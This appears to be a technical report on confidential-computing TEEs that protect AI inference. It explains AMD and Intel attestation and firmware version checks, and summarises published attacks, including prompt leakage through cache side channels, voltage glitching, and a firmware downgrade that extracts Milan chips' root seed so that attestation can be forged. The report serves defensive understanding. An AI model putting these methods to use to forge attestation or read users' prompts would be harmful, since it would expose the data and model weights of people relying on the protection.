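# Firmware downgrade and hardware side-channel attacks on trusted execution environments that host AI workloads

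## What attestation proves about a machine running an AI model

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a hardware-protected area of a computer meant to keep code and data safe from the machine's own operator. Companies have long encrypted data on disk and on the network. That protection ends when an AI model processes a prompt, because the prompt then sits in memory as plain text, as Kerner (2026) explains in *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference so even Cohere cannot see*. A TEE extends the protection to data in use. It also lets an outsider check the machine remotely through attestation, in which the hardware signs a report on the platform, its firmware versions and the software it started. The verifier is the party or program that checks this attestation report and decides whether to trust the machine.

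Language models usually need a full operating system and a large stack of AI software, so the most convenient TEE for them is a confidential virtual machine. A virtual machine is a computer simulated in software. Many virtual machines share one server, and a program called the hypervisor divides processor time and memory among them. On an ordinary server, the hypervisor can read everything in its virtual machines. AMD's SEV-SNP and Intel's Trust Domain Extensions (TDX) are designed to prevent this while still letting the hypervisor manage the server's resources.

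### What the hardware protects

Without a TEE, whoever controls the server can read the prompt, the generated text, the model's weights and its stored intermediate results for the conversation (Asad and Grunseid, 2026, *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*). They can also read the keys that unlock the weights and, where the model acts as an agent, its passwords for other services. These secrets belong to different people. A hospital may not want its AI provider to read its prompts, and the provider may not want the cloud company that rents it servers to copy its weights. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Paper*, written with the security firm Pattern Labs, treats the two problems separately, as confidential data and a confidential model.

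In both cases the adversary is the host, meaning the machine's operator and its privileged software, including the hypervisor and the BIOS (the firmware that sets up the machine before an operating system loads).

Cryptography alone could in principle do the same job. Homomorphic encryption allows computation on data that stays encrypted, but Chrapek, Copik and colleagues (2025), in *Confidential LLM Inference*, put its overhead at up to 10,000 times ordinary computation. They measured a throughput loss of 4–8% for language models on Nvidia's H100 GPUs in confidential mode. On the newer B200, Asad and Grunseid found a loss of about 1–3% for well-configured systems and 30–40% for some standard software setups. They assumed the security guarantee held and measured only its effect on performance.

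### The parts that have to work

The trusted computing base (TCB) is all the hardware, firmware and software that must work correctly for the protection to hold. AMD and Intel build their TCBs differently.

AMD's secure processor, a small processor inside the main chip that runs its own firmware, starts confidential virtual machines, manages their memory keys and signs their attestation reports. Intel relies on the TDX module, a program signed by Intel that runs on the main processor in a mode closed to all other software. The hypervisor must call the module to create, schedule or delete a confidential virtual machine. Both designs also depend on microcode, the updatable low-level code that controls how a processor carries out its instructions. Updates for all of these parts reach the machine through the host, which both designs treat as untrusted.

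Each confidential virtual machine has its own memory encryption key, held in hardware where software cannot read it. Encryption hides the memory's contents but does not stop tampering. A hypervisor could save an encrypted page and restore it later (a replay), or point two of the virtual machine's addresses at the same physical memory. AMD's SEV-SNP is meant to prevent this by ensuring that a virtual machine reading a private page either sees the value it last wrote there or receives an error (AMD white paper, 2020). The chip enforces this rule with the Reverse Map Table (RMP), which records who owns each 4-kilobyte page and the address at which the owner should see it. Only the owner may write to the page.

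AMD's original design let the hypervisor read the encrypted bytes, on the assumption that encryption kept them confidential. The hypervisor can therefore watch the ciphertext change, even though it cannot decrypt it. AMD later added ciphertext hiding, an optional feature that blocks these reads. AMD's product page lists it for the EPYC 8005 generation. On Intel's TDX, a hypervisor that tries to read the ciphertext gets a fixed pattern instead. According to Intel's white paper, TDX by default also stores a 28-bit check value with each small block of memory and shuts the virtual machine down if the value is wrong. A lighter mode omits the check value and keeps only an ownership mark. The platform's certificates show which mode is on, so a verifier can require the stronger one.

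None of this covers the GPU, where most of the model's computation happens. Nvidia's confidential mode extends the boundary to include the GPU, which starts in a protected state. The system encrypts the GPU's link to the processor and the links between GPUs. Nvidia also disables detailed timing and profiling tools in this mode because they could leak protected data.

### One request from start to finish

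The host starts the virtual machine by loading an initial image into its memory. AMD's slides *AMD SEV-SNP Attestation* (Powell, 2022) list what a malicious provider could do at this point, including altering the image and configuring the platform insecurely. To expose changes to the image, the trusted hardware or firmware computes a cryptographic fingerprint of the initial contents, called a measurement, which changes if the image does. On TDX, software inside the virtual machine can add measurements of code it loads later.

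On AMD machines, the virtual machine then requests an attestation report from the secure processor over an encrypted channel. The report contains the measurement, an identifier for the chip and the firmware versions, among other fields (Paradžik, Derek and Horvat, 2024, *Formal Security Analysis of the AMD SEV-SNP Software Interface*). The secure processor signs it with an attestation key specific to either the cloud provider or the chip. The chip-specific key, the VCEK, depends on the chip's secrets and firmware versions, so different firmware should produce a different key.

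Intel's attestation process has an extra step. The TDX module has the processor create a local report with a check value that only the same machine can verify. The hypervisor passes this report to a quoting enclave, a small program protected by SGX, Intel's older TEE technology. The enclave verifies the check value and signs the result with its attestation key, producing what Intel calls a quote. The hypervisor can delay or drop the report, but any alteration would make the check fail.

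The virtual machine can put its own public key in the report before the hardware signs it, which ties the report to a connection. A client that encrypts a message to that key has evidence that only the attested virtual machine can decrypt it.

The verifier then checks the signature and follows a chain of certificates back to AMD or Intel. It compares the measurement with the one it expects, and the firmware versions with the oldest ones it will accept. On a machine with a confidential GPU, it also needs a report from the GPU. Swidowski, Moghimi and colleagues (2026), who reviewed TDX for Google in *Security Assessment of Intel TDX with Support for Live Migration*, stress that Intel's certificates establish only that a quote came from a genuine Intel platform. The customer is responsible for deciding whether the quote's contents are good enough, even when an outside service does the checking.

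If the report passes, a key service releases the key to the weights or other stored data. Red Hat's *Enhancing AI inference security with confidential computing* (2025) describes this order, in which access to the private data or proprietary model comes only after attestation. A separate key is necessary because the memory key lasts only as long as the virtual machine, while the weights have to survive restarts and move between servers.

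The user can now send a prompt, and Miller (2026), in *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference*, describes the usual path. The prompt travels encrypted, sometimes through a reseller, to a proxy inside the confidential virtual machine, and the proxy decrypts it. Software then splits the text into tokens, the numbered word fragments that a model takes as input. This step typically runs on the CPU, and the memory locations it reads depend on the text. The tokens cross the encrypted link to the GPU, the model runs, and the answer returns by the same path.

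A valid report is evidence of three things, which Intel lists for TDX as genuine hardware, active protections and a trusted initial software state. "Trusted" here means that the software matches what the verifier expected, but it may still have bugs. Breaches at two companies that sell private inference, NEAR AI and Phala, did not require a fault in the processor. Miller describes a November 2026 attack on NEAR AI in which the intruder ran malicious code by exploiting flaws in the company's proxy and in the model-serving program inside the TEE. In the Phala breach, the affected server was running in a developer mode that bypassed the protection.

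### What AMD and Intel include and exclude

AMD's first version of this technology assumed that the hypervisor might have bugs but was not malicious. SEV-SNP treats the hypervisor as malicious, along with the BIOS, device drivers, attached devices and other virtual machines, and assumes they may all be working together. Intel's threat model likewise covers a hostile hypervisor, BIOS and administrator. Both companies also address downgrade (or rollback) attacks, in which someone returns a machine to older firmware or microcode with known flaws. Their main defense is to include the versions in the signed report, which works only if the verifier checks them.

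| Threat | AMD SEV-SNP | Intel TDX |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious hypervisor or BIOS | Included | Included |
| Reading memory chips offline | Included | Included |
| Tampering on the memory bus while the machine runs | Excluded | Partly included; replay excluded |
| Side channels through processor caches | Excluded | Excluded |
| Host refuses to run the virtual machine | Excluded | Excluded |

The exclusion of physical attacks matters most when the AI provider owns the building that houses the servers. AMD justified the exclusion in 2020 by saying that attacks on a live memory bus were very complex and demanded a high level of access and resources. Researchers have since carried out such attacks on AMD and Intel servers with an interposer, a device placed between the processor and a memory module to observe or disturb their traffic. Neither company brought physical attacks into scope in response.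 AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) announces no plan for mitigations, and Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) repeats that such attacks are out of scope. In a companion note, Intel (2025) advises anyone relying on a platform to understand how well it is physically protected, but customers can't learn this from firmware versions and measurements. AMD's product page now lists "Physical & Side Channel Attack Mitigations" for its EPYC 9006 processors, but this single line in a feature table is too little to conclude that AMD has changed its threat model.

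A side channel is an indirect signal, such as timing or memory access patterns, that reveals protected data. The host and the virtual machine still share caches and other circuits, so some signals remain even when encryption works perfectly. AMD's 2020 paper describes optional protection against one class of these attacks and otherwise leaves the problem to programmers, who should write sensitive code whose behavior does not depend on secrets. Intel's *TDXRay* (2026), a response to research on leaking prompts, takes much the same position. Developers of cryptographic libraries are used to writing code this way, but doing so for a whole language-model service is a much larger task.

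### Which AI companies use it

*OpenAI Starts Testing Private Inference* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI began testing Private Inference with a small group of business customers in November 2026. OpenAI describes the machines as attested confidential environments. Cohere sells confidential computing as part of its Model Vault service and plans to publish the full serving software so that auditors can inspect it. Meta uses TEEs for AI features in WhatsApp. Phala, NEAR AI and Venice, which are much smaller, make private inference a main selling point.

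Outsiders can check some systems much more thoroughly than others. *OpenPcc* (2026), which proposes an open system of this kind, rates Apple's Private Cloud Compute as the state of the art among deployed designs. Apple's system follows a security model similar to that of iOS. The paper finds the assurances of Google's Private AI Compute difficult to verify because Google has released neither the source code nor the compiled program. It describes Anthropic's white paper as a high-level overview that does not provide a system others could deploy.

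### Three ways the promise can fail

An attested machine may be running old firmware. Swidowski and colleagues found a flaw in the TDX module that let a hypervisor fully compromise a confidential virtual machine, and four others that leaked the module's memory. Intel has fixed all five, but a host that loads an earlier module reintroduces the flaws. A careful verifier can usually detect this because the attestation report includes a security version number, which the vendor raises when a fix matters for security. However, Paradžik and colleagues analyzed a formal model of AMD's interface and found a way for a provider to make a virtual machine on vulnerable firmware appear up to date, though they did not try it on real hardware.

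Data may also leak from a machine whose firmware is fully current. In *TDXRay*, Hornetz, Yavarzadeh and colleagues showed that a malicious host could recover much of a user's prompt by watching memory accesses while the CPU split the text into tokens. The attack used TDX's ordinary management functions and the caches that the host shares with the virtual machine. Such an attack does not change the attestation report, so stricter version checks do not help. Preventing it requires new hardware or changes to the software inside the virtual machine.

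Finally, the report itself may be false. Someone who extracts an attestation key can sign a report for an unprotected machine and fill in whatever versions and measurements will pass verification. A host might also present a genuine report from a different machine as its own. Intel acknowledges that interposer attacks can expose SGX attestation keys. An SGX enclave also produces TDX quotes, so a break in SGX can undermine TDX reports too. If a downgrade exposes the secrets from which a chip derives its signing keys, an attacker can use old firmware to forge reports that claim the latest version.

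## How a processor reports the age of its firmware

An attestation report from an AMD server contains raw version numbers, and the verifier has to know which ones are too old. Intel publishes a rating for each combination of versions on each processor model, so a verifier for Intel machines usually looks up the rating. GPUs report their firmware versions separately.

### The version numbers in an AMD report

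AMD's *SEV Secure Nested Paging Firmware ABI Specification* (2025) defines an eight-byte structure for the version numbers of the TCB's components, with one byte for each. The Milan and Genoa generations of AMD's EPYC server processors use four of the bytes, for the secure processor's boot loader, its operating system, the SNP firmware that manages confidential virtual machines, and the microcode. AMD labels the operating-system byte "TEE", although the byte covers only that component. The newer Turin generation adds a fifth version number and arranges the bytes differently, so the verifier also needs the processor's family and model, which the attestation report includes.

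The numbers for the secure processor's components are security version numbers, which may not change in a new build that has no security fix. The microcode number is a patch level. AMD uses the lowest patch level across all cores, so one core with old microcode lowers the number for the whole machine.

A verifier has to compare the components one by one. Suppose it requires at least microcode 219 and SNP firmware 24 on Milan, but compares all eight bytes as one number. A machine with microcode 220 and SNP firmware 10 would pass, because the microcode occupies the most significant byte. The IETF's *CoRIM-SEV* (2024), a draft format for publishing the values a verifier should expect, warns that this kind of comparison is vulnerable to downgrade attacks.

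AMD publishes minimum firmware versions in its security bulletins. In February 2024, *SEV-SNP Firmware Vulnerabilities* described a flaw that could let a privileged attacker read stale data from other virtual machines. According to the bulletin, the flaw is fixed in SNP firmware version 20 or later on Milan and 18 or later on Genoa. A verifier therefore needs a separate minimum for each processor generation, because a minimum of 18 for both would let in vulnerable Milan machines and a minimum of 20 for both would exclude some patched Genoa machines.

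### Four values for one machine

Each report contains this set of version numbers four times, and the four can differ:

- The current TCB lists the versions running now.
- The committed TCB lists the oldest versions to which the host can return through a live update.
- The reported TCB determines which key signs the report. The host chooses this value, but the firmware rejects anything above the committed TCB.
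- The launch TCB lists the versions that were running when the host created the virtual machine or imported it from another server.

AMD separates the current version from the committed version so that a host can try new SNP firmware before adopting it. In AMD's example, a machine starts with version 1.51.1 and the host provisionally loads 1.51.21. The current version becomes 1.51.21, while the committed version stays at 1.51.1. If something goes wrong, the host can reload 1.51.1. It cannot load any other version until it rolls back or commits. Committing raises the committed version to 1.51.21, after which the firmware will not install anything older. The running firmware performs this check itself, so the check is only as reliable as that firmware.

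The host can make these changes without stopping its virtual machines. A verifier that checks only the current TCB could therefore release a model's decryption key to a machine with patched firmware, and the host could then restore the flawed version while the virtual machine still held the key. The verifier can prevent this for live updates by also checking the committed TCB.

The launch TCB lets a verifier identify a virtual machine that started on flawed firmware and kept running through the update. The machine's current and committed TCB versions look fine, but the host may already have used the flaw to read its memory. A cautious verifier can require a virtual machine that started after the fix.

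AMD introduced the reported TCB to give customers time to fetch new certificates after a firmware update. New firmware versions bring a new signing key, and customers need the matching certificate before they can check a report. The host can install an update, keep reporting the old version while customers prepare, and then report the new one.

The reported TCB is the most important of the four for security, because AMD's certificate ties the signing key to that value. The current TCB is backed only by a signature made with that key. Someone who stole a chip's key for version 23 could sign a report that lists version 24 as the current TCB, but the key would not match a certificate for version 24.

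### A patched machine that reported an old version

Red Hat's bug report *The TCB versions did NOT match on Milan* shows that these values can differ by accident. A tester enabled SEV-SNP on a Milan server and ran `snphost`, a tool that checks whether a host is ready for confidential virtual machines. Every check passed except the one comparing the running and reported versions. The report also quotes the minimum versions from an AMD bulletin, AMD-SB-3019.

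| Component | Running | Reported | Minimum quoted from AMD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boot loader | 4 | 4 | None |
| Secure processor's operating system | 0 | 0 | None |
| SNP firmware | 24 | 23 | 24 |
| Microcode | 213 | 213 | 219 |

The startup log shows that Linux had updated the SNP firmware from 1.55.17 to 1.55.29, which corresponds to version 24. An uncommitted update would explain the mismatch, because the reported TCB cannot exceed the committed one. A host that deliberately kept the reported value at an older version would produce the same mismatch.

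A verifier that requires version 24 in the reported TCB would refuse this machine, even though version 24 was running. The refusal would be reasonable, because the processor would sign the report with the key for version 23. If the update was uncommitted, the host could also still roll it back. The operator can fix this by committing the update, which prevents a rollback and raises the reported TCB to match the installed firmware, according to the Linux kernel's *The Definitive SEV Guest API Documentation*.

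Committing would not have made the machine fully current, because its running and reported microcode versions were both 213 and the bulletin lists 219. `snphost` compares the machine's running values with its reported ones, so it would no longer have flagged a mismatch after the commit. A verifier applying the whole bulletin would still have rejected the machine.

The customer can also set a minimum firmware version in the launch policy, a set of rules that the firmware binds to a virtual machine for the machine's lifetime. This minimum covers only the first two parts of the version number, so it cannot allow 1.55.29 while rejecting 1.55.17.

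### Fixes that appear as a flag

Version numbers leave out how the operator has configured the machine. For that, the report has a field of platform-information bits, each of which is on or off. They show whether:

- simultaneous multithreading, which lets two threads share a core, is on
- the system encrypts all of its memory by default
- the memory uses error-correcting codes
- the operator has disabled the processor's power-consumption readings, which can act as a side channel
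- ciphertext hiding is on
- the firmware has checked the memory for aliases since the last reset and found none.

An alias is a second address for the same physical memory, which could let a host bypass the first address's protection. The last bit, number 5, returns to zero at every reset. The launch policy can require some of these settings, including ciphertext hiding and disabled power readings.

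In August 2026, AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* (2026), also known as AMD-SB-3033, disclosed that an attacker with physical access could potentially run code on the secure processor. AMD considers the attack outside its threat model but had released fixes for the EPYC 7003, 8004, 9004 and 9005 series in November and December 2025. According to the bulletin, platform-information bit 5 now also indicates that the fix is present on all four series. The bulletin notes that the Milan package left the boot loader's version number unchanged, so a verifier that checked only that number could not distinguish an updated Milan machine from one without the fix.

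Bit 5 may not prove that a machine has the newer fix. AMD had already defined the bit in January 2025, as part of the fix for an earlier aliasing flaw, CVE-2024-21944. It is unclear from the bulletin whether a machine with only that earlier fix would also set the bit. If it would, the bit is necessary but not sufficient evidence of the newer fix, and the operator's own records of the installed package also matter.

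AMD is adding a more general mechanism. A *crypto/ccp* patch posted to the Linux kernel mailing list in June 2026 adds support for a command, defined in revision 1.58 of AMD's specification, that lets the host check which fixes the firmware supports and which it has verified. Each fix has its own bit. The meaning of each bit varies by platform and bug (Linux kernel, 2026), and AMD publishes it in the relevant bulletin.

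### How Intel turns versions into a rating

Intel's TCB also has parts with separate security version numbers, including the processor hardware, the TDX module and the loaders that install the module. Swidowski and colleagues note that the platform checks these numbers against a threshold at startup and also includes them in attestation. Intel's certification service issues each certificate for a specific platform and set of version numbers.

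The same service publishes a list of TCB levels for each processor model. Each level is a set of minimum version numbers with a rating. The verification software starts with the newest level and works down until it finds one where the platform meets every minimum, so one outdated component is enough to give the whole machine an older level. On a support forum, the owner of a server with a Xeon Gold 5320 did not understand why Intel's changes affected it. Intel replied that the first of the processor's version numbers was 4 and the latest was 7, and suggested checking the microcode that the BIOS had loaded.

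Intel's *Platform TCB*, part of the documentation for its Trust Authority verification service, explains all the ratings below except Revoked.

| Rating | Latest security updates installed? | What remains to be done |
|---|---|---|
| UpToDate | Yes | Nothing; no known advisories apply |
| SWHardeningNeeded | Yes | Change the software inside the TEE to avoid a known flaw |
| ConfigurationNeeded | Yes | Change a hardware setting |
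| ConfigurationAndSWHardeningNeeded | Yes | Change both |
| OutOfDate | No | Install the updates |
| OutOfDateConfigurationNeeded | No | Install the updates and change a hardware setting |
| Revoked | Not applicable | Stop trusting this level, which Intel has withdrawn |

A fully updated machine can therefore be rated below UpToDate. For some SGX flaws, Intel returns ConfigurationNeeded whenever hyper-threading, its name for simultaneous multithreading, is on. SWHardeningNeeded does not show whether a particular virtual machine contains the required software change. A customer who knows exactly what went into the virtual machine's image can find out by checking the measurement.

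### When the required level changes

Intel calls the process of raising the required level a TCB recovery. It releases the fixed components, then publishes a new list that gives machines without them a lower rating. The new list can change a server's status from UpToDate to OutOfDate without any change to the server itself.

The timing depends on which version of the list a verifier requests. Intel's *Platform Security Guidance* describes an "early" list, available on the day of public disclosure, and a "standard" list, which follows twelve months later and is the default. Recovery 20 appeared on August 12, 2025 and became the default a year later. Recovery 21, which covers only TDX, appeared on February 10, 2026 and becomes the default on February 10, 2027.

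In December 2026, a verifier using the default therefore still applies the requirements of August 2025. On fourth-generation Xeon servers, the required TDX module version is 1.5.16. The flaws that Swidowski and colleagues found in the TDX module are fixed only in version 1.5.24 and later. A server without those fixes can still count as up to date by default, ten months after Google published the details. Trust Authority applies each recovery immediately, so it can rate the same quote OutOfDate on the same day. Anyone who runs their own verifier should request the early list.

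Even the early list can lag behind a fix. For one flaw, Intel had released new microcode while the recovery was still only planned, so the rating could not yet require the update. A frozen list also leaves out flaws disclosed later. In August 2026, Intel (2026) disclosed further high-severity flaws in the TDX module, which the February requirements could not have covered.

An operator may also install a fix before attestation reflects it. Some microcode updates count toward attestation only once a new BIOS delivers them, even if the operating system can load the same microcode while the machine is running. In 2025, Intel acknowledged that its early list had wrongly shown some servers as needing a BIOS update when microcode loaded by the operating system should have been enough. As in the Red Hat case, a verifier could refuse a machine that had the fix.

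### Who sets the minimum

Customers who use Intel's tools make the final decision themselves. Besides the rating, Trust Authority gives the verifier the date of the platform's TCB level and the IDs of the security advisories that apply to it. The verifier can accept Intel's rating, add stricter conditions or allow a grace period. Intel publishes sample policies for a minimum date, a grace period and lists of acceptable or unacceptable advisories.

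These samples need to be used with care. The one for grace periods accepts a machine if its rating is good enough or if its TCB level is less than seven months old, although a comment in the code wrongly says that both conditions must hold. The ratings it treats as good enough include the three that mean a machine needs a software or hardware change. The seven months run from the date of the machine's own TCB level, not from the recovery that made that level out of date. If that level dates from August 2025, the grace period would have ended in March 2026, only about a month after the February recovery.

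Intel's verification library sometimes omitted advisories for the TDX module, so a policy that rejected machines with a particular advisory could accept a machine it should have rejected. The omissions did not affect the ratings or dates, and Intel fixed the library in late 2025.

AMD's report has no equivalent rating. Its owner-supplied launch policy can enforce a few conditions, but someone still has to read AMD's bulletins, convert them into a minimum for each processor generation and component, and add any platform-information bits. This gives the verifier direct control and lets it require a fix as soon as AMD publishes the number. But if nobody updates the verifier's AMD policy, it never gets stricter, whereas an Intel verifier on the default settings tightens automatically, though a year late.

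The difference also matters for old processors. Intel may sell extended updates after the normal servicing period. Once all servicing ends, Intel stops assessing the processor for new flaws, and from the next recovery the early list no longer gives it UpToDate or any other positive rating. An AMD report keeps showing the last version numbers, and the verifier has to decide when even the newest firmware for that chip is no longer acceptable.

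## How a downgrade exposed the root secret of AMD's Milan processors

Checking version numbers only helps if a machine running old firmware cannot sign a report that lists new firmware. AMD's first confidential virtual machines did not prevent such false reports. AMD then redesigned its attestation key, starting with the EPYC 7003 (Milan) series, the first processors to support SEV-SNP. In 2026, two researchers showed that an attacker could use software alone to extract the secret behind all of a Milan chip's keys.

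### One key for the life of the chip

AMD introduced SEV, the predecessor of SEV-SNP, in 2016. Each processor had a Chip Endorsement Key, which authenticated the machine when a customer started a virtual machine on it. The secure processor derived this key from a secret in the chip's fuses, which store bits permanently. The derivation did not use the firmware version, so the key stayed the same through every update.

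Buhren, Werling and Seifert (2019), in *Insecure Until Proven Updated*, studied the first EPYC generation, code-named Naples. They found a flaw in how the secure processor's operating system checked signatures, and used it to run modified firmware and read out the key. AMD had released a fix, but Naples processors accepted any firmware that AMD had signed for them, including the flawed version. A host could therefore downgrade a patched machine and take its key. They extracted the keys of three processors and confirmed that AMD's certificates validated signatures made with them.

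A dishonest cloud provider could use a stolen key to sell SEV protection without providing it. The customer would see a valid certificate chain and send the password for the virtual machine's disk. Buhren and colleagues suggested a financial motive, since encryption stops a hypervisor from saving memory by merging identical pages from different customers. A rogue administrator could also pose as the destination when a virtual machine moved between servers. The source machine, even with fully patched firmware, would then encrypt the virtual machine's memory for the impostor. In both attacks, the stolen key could come from any Naples machine.

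AMD told the researchers that it could revoke the signing key for old firmware by changing a fuse setting. The researchers examined ten firmware images from five motherboard makers and found no sign that AMD had done this. Even if it had, the host controls the update that would deliver the revocation, and an attacker needed only one machine without that update. Customers could not confirm that a machine was patched, because the key was equally valid on old and new firmware.

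### How the versioned key works

SEV-SNP signs reports with the version-dependent VCEK instead of the fixed key. The processor derives the VCEK from a chip secret called the root seed, which is stored in separate fuses. Milan also keeps the old fixed key for virtual machines that use earlier forms of SEV.

Buhren, Jacob and colleagues (2021), in *One Glitch to Rule Them All*, worked out the derivation from AMD's firmware. It relies on SHA-384, a hash function that is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. Security version numbers run from 0 to 255. For a component at version *v*, the chip applies the hash 255 − *v* times:

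seed for version *v* = SHA-384 applied (255 − *v*) times to the starting seed

For the first component, the starting seed is the root seed. It is hashed 231 times to produce the seed for version 24 and 235 times for version 20. Anyone with the version 24 seed can therefore get the version 20 seed by hashing it four more times. Going from 20 to 24 would mean reversing four hashes, which is infeasible. AMD needs older seeds to be derivable from newer ones because a host may keep reporting an older version for a while after an update.

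The full key combines eight such chains, one for each version byte, including the unused ones. When the boot loader's chain ends, the chip puts a block of zeros in front of the result and hashes it once more to produce the seed for the next component, the secure processor's operating system. The reserved bytes, the SNP firmware and the microcode follow in that order. On the Milan server in Red Hat's bug report, the reported versions require 251 hashes for the boot loader, 232 for the SNP firmware and 42 for the microcode.

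The chip also has to keep the root seed away from any firmware that the host can replace. It relies on the boot ROM, the first code to run on the secure processor, which AMD fixes in the chip at manufacture. The boot ROM reads the root seed, computes the boot loader's chain, blocks further reads of the seed and passes on only the derived values. If a flaw in boot loader version 3 exposes those values, an attacker can sign for version 3 and below, but a verifier that requires version 4 is safe.

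The order of the chains also matters, because an attacker with the seed from an old boot loader can continue the derivation with any version numbers for the later components, even 255 for the SNP firmware and microcode. Buhren, Jacob and colleagues noticed this and did not consider it a vulnerability, because the resulting key is still tied to the old version of the boot loader, the more privileged component. But that protects only verifiers that set a minimum boot loader version. The AMD minimums quoted in Red Hat's report covered only the SNP firmware and microcode, so a verifier that checked only those minimums could accept a report forged with an old boot loader's seed.

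### Extracting the seed with physical access

Buhren, Jacob and colleagues also broke the scheme with a fault-injection attack, which disturbs a chip's operating conditions to cause errors. Before loading firmware, the boot ROM checks that the public key stored with it is AMD's. By briefly lowering the supply voltage at the right moment, the researchers sometimes got the boot ROM to accept their own key instead. They could then sign their own firmware and give it any version number.

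They chose version 255, for which the boot ROM applies no hashes to the root seed. Their firmware therefore received values from the top of the chain, which were enough to derive the Milan chip's VCEK for every possible combination of versions. The boot ROM trusts the version number in a firmware file because the file is signed, so once the signature check no longer worked, they could use any number.

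The attack worked on all three EPYC generations then on sale and used equipment that cost about $40. On the Milan chip, once the researchers had tuned the attack, about one attempt in 775 succeeded, and success took 46.5 minutes on average. Preparing that system took them less than four hours. AMD acknowledged the findings but gave no official statement.

Guards and cameras make it harder to tamper with a server in a data center, but they do little against forged reports, because the attacker can extract the keys from a different chip. Buhren, Jacob and colleagues point out that someone could buy an EPYC processor solely for this purpose and then attack remote systems without touching them.

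### Old boot firmware with a known flaw

Five years later, Shen and Qin (2026) reached the same result without touching the hardware, as described in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*. They used Milan-generation EPYC 7413 processors. Their attack requires administrator control of the host and the ability to rewrite the flash memory that holds the BIOS and the secure processor's firmware. A server's operator normally has both, often through the remote management controller, and AMD already treats the operator as hostile in its threat model.

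The first part of the attack, called MilanLaunchy, exploits a mistake in how Milan checks encrypted firmware. AMD's signature covered the decrypted firmware on Naples, but on Milan it covers the encrypted firmware. A valid signature therefore shows that AMD produced the encrypted file, but not that the file will decrypt to the code AMD wrote. An attacker who can change the decryption key can change what the secure processor runs without invalidating the signature.

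Milan checks that the decryption key is authentic, but the check uses a symmetric secret, which both creates and verifies the proof of authenticity. Every Milan chip contains the same secret, so anyone who learns it from one chip can produce valid proofs for all of them.

AMD disclosed the flaw in November 2021 as CVE-2021-26315, with almost no technical detail. Shen and Qin reconstructed it and were the first to exploit it in practice. Their exploit runs a complete boot loader chosen by the attacker on the secure processor, and the server then starts its operating system normally.

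The flaw is in the boot ROM, so AMD cannot remove it from chips it has already sold. Nothing in Milan stops a host from loading an old boot loader, either. Committing a firmware version does not help, because that only prevents rollback through a live update, and in this attack the host rewrites the flash memory and restarts the machine.

AMD's fix, starting with the MilanPI 1.0.0.3 firmware package, was to stop shipping encrypted firmware and raise the boot loader's security version number. An attacker can still downgrade to an old encrypted boot loader and take control of it. But before the attacker's code runs, the boot ROM hashes the root seed down to the old version's value and blocks access to the original. This protects the keys of newer firmware. The attacker can forge reports only for the old boot loader version, and a verifier that requires a newer one will reject them. Shen and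 Qin agree that the fix is cryptographically effective.

### Fuses that the firmware could write but not read

The 2021 fix depended on denying old firmware access to the root seed. BadFuse, the second part of the attack, gives old firmware that access.

After the boot ROM loads the root seed, a hardware latch blocks further reads until the machine loses power. Shen and Qin tried to read the protected fuses directly and got only zeros. But writes to fuses go through separate hardware, which the boot loader needs to access so that server makers can permanently tie a processor to their own signed BIOS. On chips in their factory-default state, the same access also let the boot loader change the fuses that hold the root seed and other security settings. The researchers could not tell whether AMD had omitted the write protection or had built it and never turned it on.

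This gave them two independent ways to obtain the seed. One uses an undocumented feature that stores the fingerprint of a replacement root key in the fuses. If a fingerprint is present, the boot ROM trusts that key instead of AMD's. An attacker can add their own key, sign firmware with version 255 and receive the values from the top of the chain, as in the voltage attack.

The other method targets the fuses that store the seed. Every VCEK depends on every bit of the seed, so an attacker who can alter the seed and see whether the key changes can work out the original seed. AMD had designed an error-correcting code and a checksum for these fuses, which would have restricted such changes, but neither was active.

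Both methods require running code on the secure processor, which MilanLaunchy makes possible on any Milan machine. The hash chain prevents someone with an old seed from deriving a newer one, but it offers no protection against someone who already has the root. The 2021 fix limited the attacker to the old version's seed, but the writable fuses made it possible to bypass that limit.

### Reports for any version

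With the root seed, an attacker can compute the chip's VCEK for any set of versions, including firmware that AMD has not released. Raising the minimum version therefore does not stop the attacker from forging attestation reports. The attacker can also set the flags for ciphertext hiding and other protections in those reports.

If a dishonest AI provider puts its own public key in a forged report, the client will encrypt its prompts to that key and the provider can read them. A forged report could also lead a model owner's key service to release the key that decrypts the weights.

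Using AMD's attestation key for cloud providers instead of the VCEK would not avoid the problem. According to Shen and Qin, AMD delivers the provider's key to each chip over a channel that the VCEK protects, so the provider's key is only as secure as the VCEK. Each chip has a different root seed, and extracting one does not reveal the others. But an attacker who has one chip's seed can fool a verifier that accepts any genuine Milan chip. The researchers have published source code for the whole attack.

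### AMD's response

Shen and Qin reported MilanLaunchy to AMD on January 6, 2026. AMD asked them to keep it secret until February 24, then moved the date to May 12 because the flaw also affected some Threadripper PRO workstation processors. Shen and Qin reported BadFuse on April 8.

AMD's *MilanLaunchy Firmware Loader* (2026), published on May 12, calls MilanLaunchy a "legacy attack" that AMD mitigated in 2021 and says it is not possible on firmware from MilanPI 1.0.0.3 onward. It does not mention BadFuse. AMD had answered the BadFuse report on April 29. In that message, which Shen and Qin reproduce, AMD said an internal expert saw no need for action because BadFuse first required MilanLaunchy, which relied on a vulnerability AMD had already disclosed.

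The attack depends on MilanLaunchy, as AMD says, but this is a weak reason not to act. The host chooses which firmware to load and Milan accepts the old boot loader, so the protection in newer firmware does not prevent the attack. MilanLaunchy was harmless to up-to-date verifiers because the root seed was secret, and BadFuse exposes the seed.

The Threadripper PRO 59x5WX series has the same faulty boot ROM but no VCEK. Its owners face a different risk, in which someone implants malicious firmware before the machine reaches them. AMD recommends that they turn on any available controls against unauthorized changes to the flash memory. Shen and Qin add that owners can remove an implant by rewriting the flash with an official image, and that EPYC owners who do not use SEV-SNP face the same risk.

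### What would prevent it

Shen and Qin propose several design changes, most of which address only one of the two ways to obtain the seed.

| Change | Effect | Cost or limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the replacement-root-key feature | The boot ROM trusts only AMD's key | Leaves the seed's own fuses writable |
| Include the root public key in the derivation | Firmware signed with another key gets different seeds | Leaves the seed's own fuses writable |
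| Derive keys from the firmware's contents | Altered firmware gets useless keys | Ends reporting of older versions; every new build changes the key |
| Block writes to the seed's fuses | An attacker cannot alter the seed | Leaves the replacement-root-key feature |
| Enforce the seed's error checks | The chip detects large changes to the seed | An attacker may still learn some bits |

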